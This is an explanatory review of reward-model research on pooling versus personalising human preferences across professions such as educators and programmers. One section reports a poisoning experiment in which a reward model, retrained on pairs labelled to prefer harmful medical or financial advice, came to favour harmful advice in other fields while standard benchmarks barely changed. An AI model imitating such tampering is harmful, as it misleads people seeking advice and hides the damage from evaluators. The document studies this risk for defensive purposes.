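STEM and code annotators mentioned correctness more often than general annotators did. The researchers think this is because factual correctness matters more in those subjects than in tasks such as writing a story, so the difference may come from the prompts rather than the annotators. They attribute the code annotators' frequent mentions of length and detail to the instruction about comments. The multilingual figures are low throughout because those annotators' notes were much shorter.

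The themes are also too broad to test what programmers value. "Concise" and "thorough" both count towards length and detail, though annotators usually use them to praise opposite things. "Error" counts towards correctness, even if the annotator meant the error message the user wanted to fix. No theme covers critical analysis or debugging help.

Preferred responses were on average 19.4% longer than rejected ones in the code subset, compared with 10.6% for STEM, 8.7% for general tasks and 3.6% for multilingual tasks. Programmers may have wanted fuller answers, or they may have been following the instruction to look for code comments, which make a response longer.

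### Pooled and single-field reward models

To compare the subsets, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a Bradley-Terry reward model on different combinations of the data. They tested each version on two public benchmarks. JudgeBench has pairs of correct and incorrect responses to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each of its chat pairs contains a response written by a strong model and a copy in which the benchmark's creators inserted an error, sometimes a single word. The scores below are the percentages of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

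| Training data | Samples | JudgeBench | JudgeBench coding | RM-Bench | RM-Bench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 69.7 | 59.5 | 77.1 | 63.1 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 78.4 | 68.5 |
| Code | 8,857 | 72.0 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 73.7 | 66.7 | 79.9 | 69.3 |
| All four | 40,476 | 68.9 | 71.4 | 78.5 | 66.1 |

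The model trained on general, STEM and code data beat all three single-subset models on both benchmarks, so pooling these fields did no visible harm and probably helped. But the pooled model also had far more data, so it's less clear how much of the improvement came from combining fields. A fair test would compare it with a model trained on 32,413 samples from one field.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, in which the pooled model got 258 right, the code-only model 252, the general-only model 244 and the STEM-only model 241. If two equally good models disagreed on 60 of those pairs, their scores would typically differ by about eight pairs by chance. The pooled model's lead over the code-only model could therefore easily be due to chance. Its leads over the other two are more convincing, though each figure comes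 from a search over learning rates and training lengths, which adds some uncertainty.

Adding the multilingual data lowered the JudgeBench score from 73.7% to 68.9%, with 17 fewer pairs judged correctly. The losses were in general knowledge and reasoning, while coding improved by two pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to different style preferences in the English and multilingual data. When the correct response was concise and the incorrect one was wordy, the English model chose correctly 59.8% of the time and the multilingual model 78.3%. When both responses were concise, both models were about 85% accurate.

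This conflict within the pooled data is real, but it may have little to do with who the annotators were. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the three English subsets, and another firm, Translated, recruited the multilingual pool. The multilingual annotators were more likely to call a response "slightly better" and less likely to express strong preferences. The researchers suggest that the firms may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

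The researchers also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of the responses before scoring them. One trained on all four subsets scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.4% for one trained on the three English subsets. They conclude that generative models adapt better to the distinct features of each subset. However, the difference in scores is only six pairs.

The generative models also started from a different language model, one already trained to reason at length. The generative approach scored 53.4%, barely above guessing, when it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead. So the 75.1% can't be credited to pooling or the critique alone. Each judgment also takes more than 100 times as much computation as one from a conventional reward model, which makes the generative models impractical for most policy training.

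### Why the code-only model did badly on code

The code-only model scored lowest of the six on JudgeBench's coding questions, with 23 right out of 42, when random guessing would get 21 right on average. The STEM-only model beat it on both code tests, even though the STEM annotators had skipped every task that required non-trivial code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators judged code by different standards from those used in the benchmarks. The code questions in both benchmarks come from collections of programming problems where only correctness counts. In RM-Bench, even the correct solutions often lack comments. The annotators also had to consider comments and coding style, which developers care about in everyday work. A model that has learned to reward well-commented code may therefore score a wrong solution with good comments above a correct one without them.

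RM-Bench's difficulty levels support this explanation. In its easy pairs, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, while in its hard pairs the incorrect response is. The code-only model got 94.0% of easy pairs right, the highest of any model, but only 52.2% of hard pairs. The pooled English model got 92.1% of easy pairs and 71.1% of hard pairs right. The code-only model seems to have learned to reward length and formatting very strongly, and not only in code, since these scores cover all four of the benchmark's subjects.

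A model that scores low on these tests would be a poor guide to whether a repair works, but it could still fit programmers well. It might predict a software engineer's choice between two working solutions better than any other model in the table.

### A preference for length, magnified

The experiment also shows that policy training can magnify a small preference in the data. Wang and colleagues used the pooled English reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. In the data, the preferred responses were about 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones. After training, the policy's responses to three sets of test prompts were 3.4 to 3.8 times as long as before. The theory of policy training would predict strong magnification here, because the KL penalty was weak (β = 0.01). Training with the multilingual reward model left response length about the same.

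In one example, the prompt was a request for a folk tune in a text-based music notation. The original model wrote a tune and a short explanation. The policy trained with the English reward model added a guide to the notation, advice on software for playing the tune, and tips for composing another. The researchers think that beginners would benefit most from these additions, and that many general annotators may have been beginners in the subjects they judged.

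Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for longer responses was strongest among the code annotators, who had professional experience. The instruction they received about comments is a more likely cause in that subset. If so, a sentence in one field's guidelines may have helped lengthen the policy's answers on folk music, though the experiment didn't separate the effects of the subsets.

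The policy trained with the English reward model still scored much higher than the original on benchmarks with LLM judges. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the policy trained with the multilingual reward model. A practitioner who wants only the faulty line might disagree with those judges. A developer who tested only on such benchmarks would have no reason to suspect a problem.

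### What differs besides profession

Profession is only one of many differences between the subsets. The code and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people shared up to April 2023, while the general and STEM prompts came from WildChat, which runs to April 2024. In the general pool, 57% of annotators were in the United States. In the code pool, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. The instructions also differed between subsets. Because of all these differences, a gap between two reward models can't be traced to the annotators' jobs.

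The pools also match professions only loosely. Someone with a chemistry degree may be a teacher, a laboratory scientist or neither, and the general pool could include people in any job.

Anyone could run a more direct test on the published data. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of each subset for validation, or roughly 440 samples for code. One could compare how often the pooled model and the code-only model predict the code annotators' choices on such samples. If the pooled model did just as well, programmers would lose nothing by sharing it with the other pools, at least on the kinds of pairs in the dataset. The benchmark scores can't be used to test this because they don't involve the annotators' choices.

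### Specialists among very small models

Results from much smaller models favour specialists. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained one model each for chat, reasoning and safety, and an "all-at-once" model on the combined data. The models had 400 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model above. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, the specialists averaged 86.4% and the all-at-once model 75.6%. The specialists scored higher in all three areas, by 7.8 points in chat, 14.5 in reasoning and 10.1 in safety.

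This comparison gives the specialists three times as many parameters in total. Pan also trained specialists with 150 million parameters each, or 450 million together, a fairer match for the single 400-million-parameter model. These smaller specialists averaged 78.4%, which reduces the advantage to 2.8 points. They did better than the single model at chat and reasoning but slightly worse at safety (78.4% against 79.2%).

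Part of the remaining advantage may come from tuning, since Pan could choose different settings for each area, whereas the all-at-once model had to use one set for all of them. The best reasoning specialists also used a training method that changes relatively few parameters. Using specialists requires sending each pair to the right model. This is easy on a benchmark with labelled categories, but a real prompt might combine a coding question with a request for reassurance. Pan tried combining the specialists by averaging their parameters, but the resulting model didn't perform well across all three areas.

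The two studies may have reached different results because a 70-billion-parameter model has room for several sets of criteria that a tiny one can't hold. This remains a guess, since the studies also used different data and tests. Pan's models were also given both responses at once, unlike the usual reward model. The result gives some reason to separate tasks when models are small, but none to separate professions, because chat, reasoning and safety are kinds of task, not groups of people who want different things from the same response.

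### Can a general reward model adapt to the person asking?

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well existing reward models change their rankings when the prompt reveals what the person wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt to match each response, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In a task about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition matched a short, formal response, while a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers matched a casual, wordier one.

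The best of 24 reward models ranked the response that matched the person's needs above one that didn't 70% of the time (chance is 50%). It ranked the matching response first out of four about 49% of the time (chance is 25%). So current reward models use what a prompt reveals about the person's needs, but not reliably. Even when a teacher explains that the answer is for beginners, a reward model may score the more technical response higher.

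The benchmark may overstate the problem. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people inspected only a random fifth of the data, so a real teenager might prefer one of the supposedly wrong responses. The tested models may also have had little training on pairs where the same response is right for one prompt and wrong for another. Zhou and Li tested only existing models, so their results don't show how much such training would help.

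*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case, in which the prompt doesn't reveal the preference. It started with 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to each question that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On the asker's points, the responses written to cover them averaged at least 4.8 out of 5, and those written to avoid them averaged less than 1.5.

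No model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three areas. The best was Gemini 3 Flash itself, with 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. In this test the models saw only the question and the responses, with nothing about the person, so much higher accuracy would have been surprising. They did better than chance partly because many people want similar things, as Ma and colleagues point out, and probably also because the rejected responses were slightly worse in general. Raters gave the rejected responses between 4.3 and 4.6 for helpfulness and the preferred ones about 4.9.

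Reward models became less accurate when they were given up to ten of a person's earlier questions, with the background the person had provided. Ma and colleagues then trained another model to turn this history into a list of points that the person would probably want covered. Giving reward models this list restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. When they were given the person's actual list instead, their accuracy was nearly perfect.

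Something similar may apply to professions. Adding "the user is a teacher" to a prompt means the reward model must infer what teachers want, and it may get this wrong. A sentence such as "point to the mistake without giving the solution" leaves much less to infer. However, neither benchmark tested this with real practitioners, and arts or lifestyle questions are very different from marking code.

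A reward model's benchmark accuracy is also an uncertain guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. Ma and colleagues trained a small policy with each of six reward models, then compared the ranking of the policies with that of the reward models on their benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.37. They present this as an advance because two earlier benchmarks had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14, but with only six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

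### How training on one field can affect others

Training a reward model on one field can also change how it scores responses in others, sometimes for the better. Of the six models described above, the one whose preference training used only coding tasks scored highest on JudgeBench's general-knowledge questions, at 74.0%.

The effect can also be very harmful. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a leading open reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. Each pair had a sound response and a plausible but harmful one of similar length, with the harmful one always labelled as preferred. In one financial pair, the harmful response advised a new employee to give up an employer's pension contributions to pay off a credit card sooner.

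They then tested the model on 799 new pairs in eight fields, written by a different language model. Before the extra training, it never preferred the harmful response. After training on harmful medical advice, it did so in 97% of legal pairs, 100% of home-safety pairs and 55% of pairs about relationships. The average across the seven fields it hadn't trained on was 86.0%, and the corresponding average after training on financial advice was 97.3%.

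The retraining barely affected scores on standard tests. On RewardBench 2, the retrained models lost only about five points overall and still outscored another leading reward model that had not been tampered with. They also kept most of their ability to recognise unsafe responses in that benchmark, so they hadn't learned to prefer every kind of harm. The reversal was most complete for advice that resembled the training data. On broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medically trained version preferred the harmful response only 17% of the time.

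Practitioners don't consistently pick the harmful answer, so the experiment's control is a closer parallel to a profession's choices. For the control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. The resulting model rated the harmful response higher in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones.

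In the control, training the model to favour politeness weakened its ability to distinguish good advice from bad. The average score gap in favour of the sound response fell from 37 points to 3. Part of this drop is a harmless change of scale, because all the model's scores moved closer together. But the average gap also fell relative to its spread, from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3, which explains why some pairs ended up in the wrong order.

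One possible reason, according to the researchers, is that the model learned to favour reassurance over detail. The more polite responses tended to be less specific, often leaving out likely causes or named alternatives, while the harmful responses in the test tended to be the more reassuring ones. Data meant to teach one quality can therefore also teach others that happen to accompany it.

These results come from two reward models made by the same developer, mostly with one training run per setting. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy with the altered reward models, so any harm to the finished system is an inference. The control also gives little evidence of how a larger or more varied set of choices would behave.

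Still, the risk is relevant to any plan to adapt a shared reward model to one profession with a modest amount of data. If teachers mark down complete solutions in beginners' exercises, a model trained further on their choices might also give complete solutions lower scores when a working programmer asks for a fix. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could by scoring the same programming and medical pairs before and after the extra training. The comparison should cover the size of the score gaps as well as the order of the responses, because in the control most pairs stayed in the right order even though the gaps had become far less reliable.

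## What can be used instead of one shared score?

Developers can replace one shared score in several ways, each of which requires them to know something different about their users. Telling the reward model exactly what a user wants seems to work well, provided someone can write it down. The best direct evidence is for training on the choices of one team of practitioners. In a university course, training a small model on teaching assistants' choices improved its feedback. Researchers have tested most of the other options only on benchmarks, writing style, films or synthetic preferences, so we can only guess how well they would work for different professions.

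### Telling the reward model what the user wants

An ordinary reward model scores a response given its prompt. The simplest change is to also give the model a text description of the user or the standard to apply. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines such a model as one that takes a principle, a prompt and several responses, and scores each response by how well it follows the principle. The principle can combine several criteria in order of priority, and the model should also handle principles that weren't in its training data. One reward model could then apply "point to the mistake without giving the solution" for a teacher and "change as few lines as possible" for a programmer.

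A preference model that scores responses against a written principle needs training pairs in which the preferred response depends on the principle. If a response that gives a hint is labeled better than one that gives the fix under every principle, the model can learn to ignore the principle.

The text can state a role, list criteria or give examples. Explicit criteria require the least guesswork, and in tests by Ma and colleagues they worked far better than a person's earlier questions.

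Examples can replace a description when people can't easily say what they want. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads a sample of someone's writing, reasons about its style, and scores two responses by how closely they match it. With one sample, their 7-billion-parameter model picked the matching response in 93.8% of pairs from news articles, 94.6% from a collection of other writing, and 92.3% from kinds of writing absent from its training, such as blogs and chat logs. The language model they started from scored between 72% and 78%. Giving the trained model three samples instead of one added at most half a percentage point.

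These figures show that the model can recognise an author's writing, but they don't test whether it can predict what that author wants to read. The matching response was either another text by the same person or a copy with up to six words swapped for synonyms. A programmer who writes terse notes may still want a full explanation of an unfamiliar error. The main tests also covered only five authors.

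Developers can also give this kind of text to the policy. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* to keep repeated rounds of preference training from drifting towards whatever most people favour. They used a language model to guess which features, in five areas such as tone and assumed background knowledge, had driven each choice in the original data. A classifier then assigned features to new prompts, and they adjusted the assignments so that the overall proportions matched the original data. Finally, they turned the features into instructions for the policy.

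The trained policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7.66% over the starting model, 2.11% more than with a standard method of repeated training. Keeping the proportions stable stops a minority preference from disappearing, but it doesn't ensure that each person gets the kind of response they prefer. If 30% of the original choices favoured detail, 30% of the new prompts will call for detail, and only clues in the prompt determine which ones.

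### Scoring qualities separately

A developer can also train a model to score each quality separately, then combine the scores using different weights for each group. The example below uses the failing function again, with invented weights and invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Quality | Hint (A) | Fix (B) | Educators' weight | Programmers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 6 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
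| Critical analysis | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Specificity | 4 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Debugging help | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the educators' weights, the totals are

A: 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.3
B: 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.0

With the programmers' weights, they are

A: 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4
B: 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

The two groups agree completely about what each response contains but rank the responses in opposite orders. A single set of weights blended from both groups would rank the hint first only if educators' weights made up more than 68% of the blend.

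Professions can share the expensive work of scoring the qualities, which trained raters do once. Each profession then supplies only enough choices to estimate its own weights. If the differences between professions are large, several hundred independent judgements per profession may be enough. A developer can also check the weights for any that look absurd.

However, the weights can't correct poor scores. If a reward model can't tell a working fix from a broken one, no set of weights will make it useful to programmers. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, uses such weights to combine several objectives. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ranked 88.4% of RewardBench's pairs correctly but only 55.8% of JudgeBench's, where guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM dates from 2024 and these tests concern correctness more than taste, so they don't settle whether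 the approach works.

A weighted sum also lets one quality make up for another. A broken fix with an excellent explanation could outscore a working fix with a dull explanation. It would be safer to apply the weights only to correct responses. Even then, the score would leave out any quality that nobody thought to include.

### Learning one person's weights

Weights can also be set for each individual. Movva and colleagues did this by extending their regression on the Community Alignment dataset so that each annotator has their own weight on each readable feature. The weights for a feature follow a bell curve across annotators, with standard deviation τ. A large τ means people disagree about the feature.

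Annotators disagreed most about whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists (τ = 0.42, while no other feature exceeded 0.22). Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A shared score would serve that 18% badly whenever a response could use either format.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether learning this one preference would improve predictions. They estimated average weights from the less active half of the annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they started from these averages, adjusted the weight on paragraphs using one to 16 of the person's conversations, and predicted the person's choices in the rest. Accuracy, measured by AUC, rose by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. With only a few conversations, it helped to pick ones where the two responses differed strongly in format.

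The gain is small partly because Movva and colleagues chose to personalise so little. They argue that personalising a harmless aspect of format avoids the risks of personalising everything, such as showing people only the political views they like. A method that personalises everything might predict choices better, but it would be harder to check.

Other methods learn a person's preferences without naming them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes PAL, which learns a set of typical preference profiles and represents each user as a mixture of them. The mixture determines the user's "ideal point", and a response scores higher the more closely its embedding aligns with that point. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PAL scored between 48.8% and 51.5%, no better than guessing. But their benchmark has only one question per person, so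 PAL had almost no data for learning each person's mixture. These methods need repeated choices from the same people, so they have nothing to learn from when a user is new.

People can supply some of the missing information by correcting what a model infers about their preferences. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condense these into 10 to 15 named dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. After each choice, the person sees what the model has inferred about their tastes and can confirm, remove or change it. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions improved predictions of later choices, and participants' edits could improve them further.

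The approach may work less well for chatbot responses, where the named dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run a human experiment on chatbot responses, so it isn't clear whether teachers or programmers would find the inferences accurate or bother to edit them.

### Separate or lightly adapted models

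A developer who doesn't want to name any qualities can give each profession its own reward model. Among very small models, separate ones did better than a shared one, but training a large model on several fields did no visible harm. Each separate model also needs enough data to learn what all the professions share, such as a preference for correct answers.

LoRA, a light way to adapt a trained model, avoids some of this cost by keeping the model's parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. A developer could keep one general judge and train a small add-on for each profession.

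Qian and colleagues used LoRA to adapt a general judge with 14 billion parameters to each of four benchmarks, using 200 to 500 examples per benchmark. To build the general judge, they had several language models compare pairs of responses, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label, trained one model to write out the whole discussion by itself, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Adaptation raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. The largest gain was on JudgeBench, from 74.5% to 77.9%. On the benchmarks where they varied the number of examples, using more than 500 added little.

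Five hundred labels may not be enough to capture a profession's preferences. The "domains" were benchmarks, and for some of them a language model wrote the wrong answers. More seriously, Qian and colleagues kept only the examples on which the panel of language models agreed with the label. If educators preferred the hint and the panel preferred the fix, the method would discard that pair, so it would tend to lose the choices that make a profession distinctive. Training directly on the labels, which Qian and colleagues suggest as future work, would avoid this.

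Adaptation can also have side effects. In one case, training a reward model on polite medical answers made it worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. A developer would need to retest the general skills of every adapted model. The developer would also need a way to send each request to the right model, which again requires finding out who is asking.

### Scoring against a rubric for the task

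A rubric moves the variation from the reward model to the task. An LLM judge marks which of the expert's criteria a response meets, and the reward is

points earned / positive points available

A teacher's rubric for the failing function might give 5 points for leading the student to the faulty line, 3 for explaining the misconception, and −6 for supplying the corrected code. A hint that leads the student to the line and explains the misconception scores 8/8. A fix that names the line and supplies the code without explanation scores −1/8. A programmer's rubric could instead give 6 points for the corrected code, and the judge would apply it just as easily.

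Language models can be very accurate judges when the criteria are clear. Ma and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model the points that each asker wanted covered, and it agreed with human raters about which response was better in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. These were easy cases, since one response in each pair covered the points and the other was written to avoid them. The study also used the askers' own points in place of criteria from professional experts.

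The main obstacle is the time it takes to write rubrics. An expert may spend many hours on one, and a rubric for one contract dispute is no use for the next. A language model can draft the criteria instead, but the drafts that Ma and colleagues tested helped reward models much less than a person's own list did. So rubrics are best for recurring tasks, such as a course exercise that hundreds of students attempt each year.

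Policy training also pushes the model towards whatever earns points. If a rubric rewards six facts but not tone, training does nothing to keep the responses kind, and the model may learn wording that scores well without helping the reader. Practitioners therefore need to compare whole responses from time to time, as well as score them on each criterion.

### Putting the worst-served group first

Sometimes developers need one policy and can't tell users apart. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, then looks for the policy that does best for whichever group is worst off:

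maximise over policies: the lowest group's average r_g − β · KL

This requires a reward estimate for each group, so the developer must either know who made each choice or infer the groups from patterns in the choices.

In the earlier example, educators' choices implied that the hint was worth 1.39 more than the fix, while programmers' choices implied that the fix was worth 1.10 more than the hint. If each group's less preferred response is worth zero and we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that writes the hint with probability p gives educators 1.39p on average and programmers 1.10(1 − p). The lower of these two averages is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.44. The policy from pooled training wrote the hint only 3% of the time.

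But the choice of zero was arbitrary. If each group's *preferred* response is worth zero instead, the same calculation gives p = 0.56. Preference data reveal only differences between scores, so they can't show which group is worse off, and the developer has to decide how to compare the groups. An extreme or badly measured group can also determine the result. And a policy that writes hints about half the time will still give many educators a fix and many programmers a hint.

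Another way to help poorly served people is to collect more of their choices. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider projects in which a language model predicts most preference labels from descriptions of people, and humans supply the rest. The predictions are worse for some people than for others. The method estimates the value of asking a person for one more label as roughly

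expected error removed × the person's weight × (current label quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where label quality is 1 minus the average squared error of the person's labels. With ρ at 1, the last term disappears and the method just reduces average error. With ρ at −5, the setting in the main experiments, removing the same error counts about 2.7 times as much for someone whose label quality is 0.6 as for someone at 0.8. A developer can also give a chosen group more weight, and Ding and colleagues doubled it.

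Relying entirely on the language model's labels made policies less accurate at predicting people's preferences. Using human labels for 20% of comparisons recovered 75–86% of the lost accuracy. However, the preferences were synthetic, and the favoured group was a random tenth of the invented people. Real educators in a pool of programmers would share preferences that the language model might get wrong in the same way each time. That could make asking educators more valuable, or it could make the method less accurate at locating the errors.

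### Training on one team's choices

All these methods try to serve several groups at once. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) instead trained a model for the staff of one university probability course, in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*. They ran it in two offerings of the course, each with about 300 students and more than ten teaching assistants.

The assistants produced preference pairs as part of their normal grading. For each student answer, they saw two suggested pieces of feedback and could choose one, edit one or write their own. If they chose a suggestion unchanged, it became the preferred response and the other became the rejected one. If they edited a suggestion or wrote their own feedback, their text became the preferred response in two pairs, each with one of the original suggestions as the rejected response. After each assignment, Woodrow and colleagues used direct preference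 optimisation to update an 8-billion-parameter model on an average of 1,408 examples. Each update took about seven hours on three graphics processors.

They then tested the adapted model against GPT-4o. Ten current or former members of the course staff compared the two models' feedback on student answers that weren't in the adapted model's training data, without knowing which model had written which. The staff preferred the adapted model's feedback 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and in the remaining 3% they thought neither was fit for students. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Evaluators who preferred the adapted model called its feedback more specific, encouraging and relevant to the problem. Those who preferred GPT-4o mentioned clarity and conciseness, and some found the adapted model wordy.

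Training on preference pairs seems to have helped. An earlier version, trained only to imitate past feedback from the course, scored 2.82 out of 5 for insight, about the same as GPT-4o's 2.79, while the adapted model scored 3.13. In real grading, assistants chose GPT-4o's suggestions more often than the earlier version's, but this reversed once preference training began.

Even so, on the last assignment the assistants supplied their own feedback 58.7% of the time. They chose the adapted model's feedback 27.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 13.8%. One assistant graded each problem, so these figures also reflect individual habits. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model with good instructions might match the adapted model without any further training.

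This option avoids some of the problems of pooling, because the people who choose also supervise the finished system and know who will receive the response. It also limits where the model is useful, since staff on another course may want something different. A team with few cases will take a long time to produce a thousand examples. The evaluators came from the same staff as the assistants, so the test shows that the feedback suited the team. Woodrow and colleagues didn't measure whether students learned more from the feedback.

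### Wrong roles, stereotypes and agreeable mistakes

Options that depend on the user's role fail when the role is wrong. A model may infer the wrong role from a prompt, or a student who wants the solution may claim to be a teacher marking homework. When the model is unsure, it can ask what the response is for, which often matters more than the user's job. A school that provides its own tool can set the role from the user's account. Elsewhere, developers can limit what a role controls. A false claim to be a doctor mostly inconveniences the person who made it if it only makes the answer more technical, but developers need better evidence than the user's claim before they let a role unlock dangerous information.

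Even a correct role can become a stereotype. Members of one profession differ widely, and an educator who wants brief answers shouldn't have to fight a model's idea of educators. The usual statistical remedy is to treat the profession's average as a starting point and move towards the person's own choices as they accumulate:

weight used = s × profession's average + (1 − s) × person's own estimate
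s = error variance / (error variance + variance within the profession)

The invented educators from earlier had an average weight of 0.8 on explanation, with a variance of 0.36. Suppose one educator's first few choices suggest a weight of zero, with an error variance of 0.36. Then s is 0.5 and the model uses a weight of 0.4. If the estimate is still zero once more choices have reduced the error variance to 0.04, s is 0.1 and the model uses 0.08. Movva and colleagues did much the same, starting from the average weights of the less active annotators. Whether starting from a profession's average would help depends on how much of the disagreement profession explains. If it explains very little, a developer might as well leave profession out. Letting people see and edit the inferences would help those whom the average describes badly.

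People sometimes choose responses that are wrong or harmful, which is a harder problem. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and Movva and colleagues found that many of the rejected refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes answered only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. A reward model fitted more closely to each voter would presumably penalize appropriate refusals even more.

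Developers can choose which qualities people's preferences may change. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 pairs in which voters seemed to have rejected an appropriate refusal. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. To adapt a model to different professions, developers would keep correctness and safety the same for every profession and adjust only qualities such as format, length and how much of the solution to reveal.

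The risk is also lower when the people choosing are competent. In the probability course, an LLM judge gave the adapted model's feedback 0.93 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4o's. This is weak evidence because the judge was GPT-4o, and it rated the assistants' own feedback no higher than GPT-4o's. But the scores show no sign that fitting the model to the assistants' preferences made its feedback less accurate.

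Critical analysis is hard to place on either side of this line. Whether people like having their reasoning examined seems to be a matter of taste, but a model that learns to leave out criticism for those who dislike it will fail to tell them when they're wrong. One compromise is to let preferences change how the model criticises a plan or argument, while still requiring it to mention any serious flaw.

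### When the chooser is not the person affected

Preference training usually assumes that the person choosing a response knows what the recipient needs. This is probably true of a programmer choosing a fix for their own project. But a teaching assistant chooses for a student, a dietitian for a client, and a lawyer for someone facing eviction, and those recipients may want a different response.

A teacher may prefer a response that gives a hint, while a student wants the solution. The teacher knows what the exercise is for, is responsible for what the student learns, and has seen what happens to students who copy answers. The student knows whether they are truly stuck, whether they understood the hint, and what else they have to do that evening. The teacher may also be wrong about what helps, since a preference for hints might come from professional custom rather than sound experience.

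Ding and colleagues suggest that a tutor designed for guided practice might give more weight to users who prefer Socratic guidance (teaching by questions) over brief answers. Weighting lets the designer apply such a decision, but someone still has to justify counting the other students less. Averaging the teacher's and the student's preferences is no better, because a response that gives half the solution may suit neither of them.

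It seems more sensible to divide the question by what each person can judge. The teacher should have the most say over how much help is allowed on an assigned exercise, as they do in a classroom. Students are better judges of whether an explanation was clear or discouraging. Whether hints lead to more learning is a factual question that neither person's preference can settle. Researchers could test it by giving students hints or solutions at random and comparing how they do later without help. If both groups did equally well, the teacher's case for withholding the solution would be much weaker.

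The answer also depends on where the student is asking. A university that supplies an AI tutor for its course can reasonably apply the staff's rules, and should tell students that it does. If the same student uses a general chatbot to learn programming for fun, there is no teacher, and a model that withheld the solution would be overriding the wishes of the only person affected. The question "why doesn't my function work?" doesn't show a reward model which setting applies, so the developer has to supply that information.

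A dietitian should have more say than a client over whether a diet is safe for someone with diabetes, but the client knows best which foods they are willing to eat. Data collectors could therefore ask practitioners and the people they serve different questions about the same response, instead of asking both groups which response is better.

### Matching the options to the conditions

| Option | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
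|---|---|---|
| State the role or criteria as text | The user or the setting makes the need clear, and training data include pairs whose label changes with the text | Only a job title is known, or people can't say what they want |
| Score qualities separately | Groups agree on what a response contains but weigh it differently, and raters can score each quality reliably | Important qualities are hard to name or score |
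| Learn each person's weights | The same people return often and differ on a few low-risk qualities | Most users are new, or the qualities affect truth or safety |
| Train separate or lightly adapted models | A profession has its own labels and a known route for its requests, and the developer can retest general skills | Labels are few and narrow, or requests mix several fields |
| Score against an expert's rubric | The task recurs and experts can say what a good response contains | Every task is new, or quality depends on tone and judgement |
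| Put the worst-served group first | One policy must serve everyone, and serious harm to a small group matters more than the average | The developer could tell users apart, or has poor data on some groups |
| Train on one team's choices | The team makes comparable choices every day, reviews the output and knows who will receive it | The model must serve other teams, or the team's choices may not benefit recipients |
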